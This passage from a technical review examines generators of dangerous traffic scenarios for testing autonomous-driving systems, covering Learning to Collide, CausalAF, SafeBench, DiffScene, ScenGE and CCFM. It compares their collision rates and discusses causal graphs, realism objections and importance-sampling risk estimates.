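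They also don't fit the theorem. In the second assumption, the worse set of causes lacks one true cause, whereas in the theorem, the worse graph has one superfluous arrow. The final version of the paper still has this mismatch, and it matters because the two faults have different effects. A network that lacks a true cause has lost information, but one with a superfluous input can learn to give that input a weight of zero, so its best possible result is at least as good as before.

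Another problem is that a crash can't, in general, be split into separate conditions on each object. For example, whether a pedestrian's position is dangerous depends on where the car is.

The theorem fails for a generator with unlimited capacity and training time. Such a generator could repeat one arrangement of objects that always causes a crash. It would reach a collision rate of 1 with any graph, even one without arrows, because the reward doesn't depend on variety.

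A more modest claim remains. When a network is small and has few crashes to learn from, each unnecessary input slows training, so a generator whose graph leaves out such inputs should perform better when training stops. The test with irrelevant vehicles supports this. A more direct test would add wrong arrows to an expert's graph one by one and record the collision rate each time.

### Where the graph comes from

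The main limitation, according to Ding and colleagues, is the assumption that the experts' graph is always correct, which may not hold in complicated scenarios. If an expert forgets the arrow from the parked car to the pedestrian, the visibility mask hides the parked car's position from the flow when it places the pedestrian, and more training cannot restore the link.

They suggested learning the graph from data instead. Ding describes this as his next step in his research summary. In a 2022 paper, the same four researchers discovered causal graphs from interventions, experiments that change one thing and record what happens.

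Haohong Lin and Ding Zhao, two of CausalAF's creators, later built a traffic generator that needs no expert graph. The generator, described in *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024), infers a new graph at each moment of the simulation. An arrow from vehicle i to vehicle j means that i's past movements affect j's next action, given the movements of all the other vehicles. It estimates these arrows from the time-to-collision between the vehicles and from the attention weights of a neural network, which show how much the network relies on one vehicle when it predicts another.

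Lin and colleagues also use the graph for a different purpose, which is to rank the vehicles by importance. They steer only the top few towards danger and let the rest drive as they would in the recordings. This is meant to limit the loss of realism, since making a vehicle more dangerous often makes it less like recorded traffic. They tested the method on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, and report gains in both realism and control.

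However, attention weights may not reliably indicate causes. When two cars brake for the same red light, each car's movement helps predict the other's, although neither causes the other to brake.

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests whether its inferred causal graphs are correct. It builds one for each scenario from a record of how the vehicles moved. In one example, the ego vehicle speeds up to get out of danger, but the vehicle behind it reacts badly and causes a collision. The researchers generated 200 graphs and used statistical tests to check whether each one implied the same independences between variables as appeared in the recorded data.

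A graph can pass this kind of test and still have arrows that point the wrong way. If two vehicles' movements are only correlated in the data, an arrow from the first to the second fits as well as the reverse. An intervention can determine the direction, and it is easy to do in a simulator. Engineers can remove the parked car, run the scene again and see whether the crash still happens.

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of change to make a safe scene dangerous. It identifies the road user whose behaviour matters most and changes that behaviour only as much as needed to eliminate the safety margin. The other road users then react according to a causal graph of their interactions.

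## What the collision rates show: shared benchmarks, realism and later methods

Learning to Collide caused fewer crashes once the ego vehicle could brake. Because the collision rate depends on the driving system as well as the generator, generators must be tested against the same driving systems on the same roads to be compared fairly. In 2022 the lab and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released a platform for such comparisons.

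### SafeBench

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) combines eight types of scenario, four generation algorithms and four driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The scenario types, each with ten routes, come from NHTSA's catalogue of situations that precede crashes, such as an obstacle in the road, a car that runs a red light, or a left turn across oncoming traffic.

Learning to Collide sets only the starting conditions of another road user. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) changes the whole path of a surrounding vehicle. The Carla Scenario Generator tries different values within handwritten rules, and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization searches for dangerous paths that satisfy fixed constraints. Ding and colleagues built Learning to Collide for a single task, a cyclist in the way of a turning car, so the SafeBench team adapted it to the other seven tasks.

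The four drivers (DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO) learned to drive in ordinary traffic through reinforcement learning. In the main tests, each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its forward speed, its turning speed, and a signal for a vehicle in front. A driver with these inputs can't detect a cyclist approaching from the side, so some of its crashes come from missing information rather than bad decisions.

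The team measured how often the scenarios made a separate SAC driver crash. They then ran every scenario on the four drivers and kept the 2,352 of 3,140 in which at least two drivers crashed.

| Algorithm | Collision rate before selection | Share of scenarios kept | Collision rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide | 48.9% | 60.1% | 78.9% |
| AdvSim | 62.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |
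| Carla Scenario Generator | 67.0% | 85.5% | 77.3% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 73.4% | 82.1% | 81.1% |

Learning to Collide has the lowest collision rate before selection. Its worst result, 14%, is for the turning car, the task Ding and colleagues built it for. Its best, 92%, is for passing another vehicle, but all four algorithms reach at least 90% on that task, so the manoeuvre is probably hard for these drivers.

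The share of scenarios kept measures transferability, and Learning to Collide again ranks last. The handwritten rules of the Carla Scenario Generator transfer best, perhaps because they don't exploit the habits of one driver. After selection, the four algorithms are within four percentage points of each other, so a team with a weak generator can still assemble a dangerous test set if it can run and discard many scenarios.

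Xu and colleagues then tested the four drivers on the selected scenarios. The overall score in the table combines ten measures, including collisions, traffic violations and how much of the route the car completes.

| Driver | Overall score, ordinary traffic | Overall score, dangerous scenarios | Collision rate, dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78.0% |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 82.9% |
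| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78.3% |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60.3% |

The collision rates are high partly because of how the scenarios were selected. If at least two of four drivers crash in every selected scenario, their average collision rate can't be much below 50%, however good they are. The actual average is 75%.

The researchers describe a trade-off between performance in ordinary traffic and in dangerous scenarios, because SAC has the best score in the first and the worst in the second. The evidence is thin, since SAC, TD3 and PPO score almost the same in ordinary traffic and DDPG scores poorly in both. The table better supports a weaker conclusion, that a good score in ordinary traffic doesn't predict one in dangerous scenarios. PPO, the safest driver here, did poorly in the lab's cyclist experiments, so the ranking of drivers also changes with the test.

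### How later papers score Learning to Collide

Researchers often use Learning to Collide as a baseline for new generators. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system, ScenGE, on SafeBench. They ran 800 scenarios per method across all eight types and averaged the results over PPO, SAC and TD3 drivers. Learning to Collide had the lowest collision rate of the six methods, 40.1%, and ScenGE had the highest, 82.0%.

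Collision rates are only comparable within one test, because the tests used different drivers. Learning to Collide's drop from 48.9% in SafeBench to 40.1% here therefore doesn't mean that it has got worse. The other baselines fell even further. Adversarial Trajectory Optimization, for example, dropped from 73.4% to 44.0%, and in the red-light scenarios from 100% to 31.7%. The 42-point gap within this test is large, although the developers of the winning method ran the test.

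Xu, Petiushko and colleagues (2025) also tested Learning to Collide in *DiffScene*, but this isn't an outside test because Zhao is a co-author. They used 100 scenarios per method in each of three settings and averaged the collision rates over SAC, PPO and TD3 drivers. The rates were 58%, 71% and 59% for Learning to Collide, and 85%, 87% and 79% for DiffScene.

In the first setting, Learning to Collide has an average collision rate of 58%, with a standard deviation of 52 percentage points across the three drivers. A spread that wide is possible only if one driver hardly ever crashed and another nearly always did. The paper reports low rates for PPO. The generator had trained against a SAC driver, so it had found scenarios that made some drivers crash but failed on another.

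The same paper reports how useful each generator is for training. A SAC driver crashed in 90% of a mixed set of test scenarios. After further training on scenarios from Learning to Collide, the best baseline on this measure, it crashed in 32%, and after training on DiffScene's it crashed in 26%. However, the driver trained with Learning to Collide still left 32% of its route unfinished, compared with 36% before the further training and 11% with DiffScene. Since it crashed much less often but got hardly any further, it had probably learned to stop.

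Some newer papers leave Learning to Collide out of their comparisons. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) presents a generator in which language models learn from earlier simulator runs, and compares it with ChatScene and a genetic algorithm called PAFOT.

### From a collision rate to a crash risk

These percentages don't measure the risk of a crash on the road. A generator with an 80% collision rate produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur in traffic, and the rate doesn't measure how much more often.

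Importance sampling can recover the real risk. Let q(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic, p(x) its probability under the generator, and g(x) 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Then

risk = E[ g(x) ] with x drawn from q = E[ g(x) · q(x)/p(x) ] with x drawn from p

The tester runs the generator's scenarios and weights each crash by q(x)/p(x), so a crash counts for less if the generator produces it more often than it would naturally occur.

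Suppose a dangerous situation has a probability of 0.00001 in ordinary traffic and 0.5 under the generator, and always ends in a crash. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 500 crashes, a collision rate of 50%. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The weights add up to 0.01, which divided by 1,000 runs gives 0.00001, the true risk. The number of crashes typically varies by chance by about 16 in either direction, an error of 3%. A tester who drew scenarios from ordinary traffic would need about 100 million runs to be as precise.

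Zhao worked on this method before the lab built its generators, in a 2016 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan and in papers on lane changes and car following. It requires the tester to know both probabilities for every scenario that ends in a crash, and the generator must be able to produce every kind of crash that can happen on the road. Suppose half the danger in the example comes from cyclists on the left and half from cyclists on the right, but the generator produces only cyclists on the left. The tester still sees 500 crashes, but the natural probability of the left-hand cases is only 0.000005. Each crash therefore gets a weight of 0.00001, and the estimate is 0.000005, which is half the true risk, but the tester could not detect the error from the 1,000 runs.

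The modes that Learning to Collide misses are therefore a more serious problem for estimating risk than for finding failures. Citing later work from Zhao's lab, Xu and colleagues warn that importance sampling worked for simple models but may consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems.

The multimodal generator nearly meets the method's requirements, since its flow gives p(x) and the plausibility prior gives an approximate q(x). But the German recordings behind that prior contain few examples of rare behaviour, so q is least reliable for dangerous scenarios. If q is double its true value for the scenarios that cause crashes, the estimated risk is also doubled.

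### The realism objection

A collision rate also doesn't show whether the crash could happen to a real car. Wang and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto raised this objection in 2021, and their criticism covered both of the lab's cyclist generators. These generators test a simplified planner that knows exactly where every road user is. A real car has to work out those positions from its sensors, and may fail because one vehicle hides another. The generators also cover only a handful of scenes.

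AdvSim starts from recorded traffic instead. It alters the path of a nearby vehicle within physical limits, then recomputes the laser-scanner data, including the areas the vehicle now hides. The team tested four complete driving systems, which turn sensor data into a planned path. The average collision rate rose from about 14% in the original scenes to 33% in the altered ones. In one system, vehicle detection accuracy fell from 82% to 73%, a kind of failure that a test that assumes perfect perception can't find. But each system planned five seconds of driving from one second of data and then had to follow that plan, so it couldn't brake when the danger became obvious.

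Liu and colleagues object to predefined threats and list Learning to Collide among "rule-based strategies". That label is inaccurate because Learning to Collide uses a network that learns where to put the cyclist. But people did decide in advance that there would be one cyclist and which four numbers the network could set.

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Learning to Collide among the methods that aim for crashes without checking whether they are informative or physically meaningful. A crash that no driver could have avoided reveals no fault in the driving system. ScenePilot first checks braking distances. If two cars drive towards each other at 15 m/s each and can brake at 7.5 m/s², each needs 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop, so braking alone can't prevent a collision when the gap is below 30 metres. ScenePilot then estimates whether a car could still move far enough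 sideways in the time left. It trains its generator to find scenarios where the tested car crashes even though the crash was avoidable by this measure.

A moment-by-moment test like this can miss earlier mistakes. When a pedestrian steps out five metres in front of a car, it may be too late to stop, but a careful driver would have slowed down before passing the parked vehicle that hid the pedestrian.

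### The lab's replies

The lab's first attempt at more realistic scenarios was the plausibility prior. RealGen, from 2023, uses recordings more directly. In their research poster *Probabilistic Risk Evaluation for Safety-Critical Intelligent Autonomy*, Ding and Zhao describe it as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up similar recorded scenarios and uses them as examples for new ones, such as a vehicle that yields or overtakes. They report that RealGen produces more realistic scenarios than other retrieval-based methods. That comparison doesn't show how RealGen would perform against an adversarial generator or how dangerous its scenarios are.

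DiffScene tries to combine realism with danger. Xu, Petiushko and colleagues trained its diffusion model on 6,995 ordinary trajectories. After each step of noise removal, they shift the trajectory towards a higher value of

J = λ₁ · J_safety + λ₂ · J_function + λ₃ · J_constraint

J_safety is the negative of the smallest distance to the ego vehicle, plus a bonus for a collision, which is almost the same as the reward in Learning to Collide. J_function is the share of its route that the ego vehicle fails to complete, and J_constraint penalises unusual speeds. The weights λ are set by hand. A second network learns to predict J, so the generator can be trained with gradients even though the driving system is a black box.

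By the paper's measures, DiffScene's vehicles move more naturally than those of Learning to Collide. In the first setting, the distance between their accelerations and those of ordinary driving is 0.37, compared with 0.62 for Learning to Collide. The paper's standard for ordinary driving is a car controlled by SAC in the simulator, and the training trajectories come from similar simulated drivers. The result therefore shows that DiffScene imitates those drivers well, but it is weak evidence that DiffScene resembles human traffic. There is still a tradeoff between danger and realism, because more shifts per step raise the collision rate and make the paths less natural.

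### Three systems from 2026

ScenGE keeps the adversarial search and SafeBench's simple drivers, but uses a language model to choose the threat. The model starts with a harmless scene and looks up relevant entries in a collection of traffic rules, driving-test questions and typical pre-crash situations. It then describes a road user who breaks the rules in a plausible way, and writes the scene as code for CARLA. This replaces the fixed cyclist of Learning to Collide and the expert's graph in CausalAF. In a second stage, ScenGE alters the paths of four background vehicles so that they crowd the ego vehicle or block its view. Changing six vehicles lowered the collision rate from 82% to 78%, possibly because the traffic became so odd that the drivers drove more cautiously.

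Liu and colleagues also tested ScenGE outside SafeBench. Thirty licensed drivers rated videos of its scenarios 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility. On a closed road, a real automated vehicle reacted too late in 11 of 15 trials with a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstacle. These results are better evidence against the realism objection than any simulated collision rate, though they cover only two staged scenarios and one unnamed vehicle. The driving score of LMDrive, a system based on a vision-language model, fell only from 87.7 to 80.4 out of 100, which suggests that much of ScenGE's 82% collision rate is due to the weakness of the reinforcement learning drivers.

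The company Waabi changed the goal from crashes to near misses. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that real road users don't try to hit anyone, so a generator should learn from dangerous moments that happened on real roads. Their generator, like the multimodal one, uses a flow to transform one distribution into another, but it doesn't attack a driving system. One network compresses traffic scenes into short codes, and a second learns to move the code of an ordinary scene towards the codes of dangerous ones. Stopping halfway gives a milder scenario. Waabi had only about 500 recorded dangerous scenes, so it added roughly 10,000 simulated ones.

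The team counts a near miss when the time-to-collision falls below three seconds. The generator produced near misses in 45.8% of test scenes, and 1.6% of road users collided. The corresponding figures for STRIVE, an older adversarial method, were 30.2% and 7.0%. The test set contains only about 100 scenes, so the difference in near misses is about 15 scenes. These figures describe the generated traffic, not the performance of any driving system, so a developer would still have to find out which scenes a particular car handles badly.

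*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) kept the crash as the goal but replaced the reward with a hard constraint. Its system, collision-constrained flow matching, picks a vehicle and one of four collision types, such as a rear-end crash. A flow trained on recorded traffic then generates the vehicle's path step by step. After each step, the system corrects the path to meet the ego vehicle's predicted path at the chosen point, angle and severity. This correction raised the flow's collision rate from 8.2% to 46.4%, while adding a DiffScene-style incentive to the same flow raised it only to 10.2%.

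The 46.4% collision rate is for a rule-based planner on the nuScenes dataset. Against PDM, a planner that explicitly avoids collisions, the rate was 36.1%. The constraint doesn't guarantee a crash because the ego vehicle replans twice a second and may get out of the way. About 84% of the generated events matched the chosen collision type. Neither of the lab's cyclist generators offers this much control.

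Li and colleagues also tested the traffic generator that Lin, Zhao and others built to infer causal graphs. It had a collision rate of 4.0% over eight seconds, but its vehicles moved most like those in the recordings. CCFM had the most crashes, and its vehicles moved less realistically than those of two of its three competitors. CCFM's developers acknowledge that they didn't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones, so it's unclear how many of the crashes a better driving system could have prevented.
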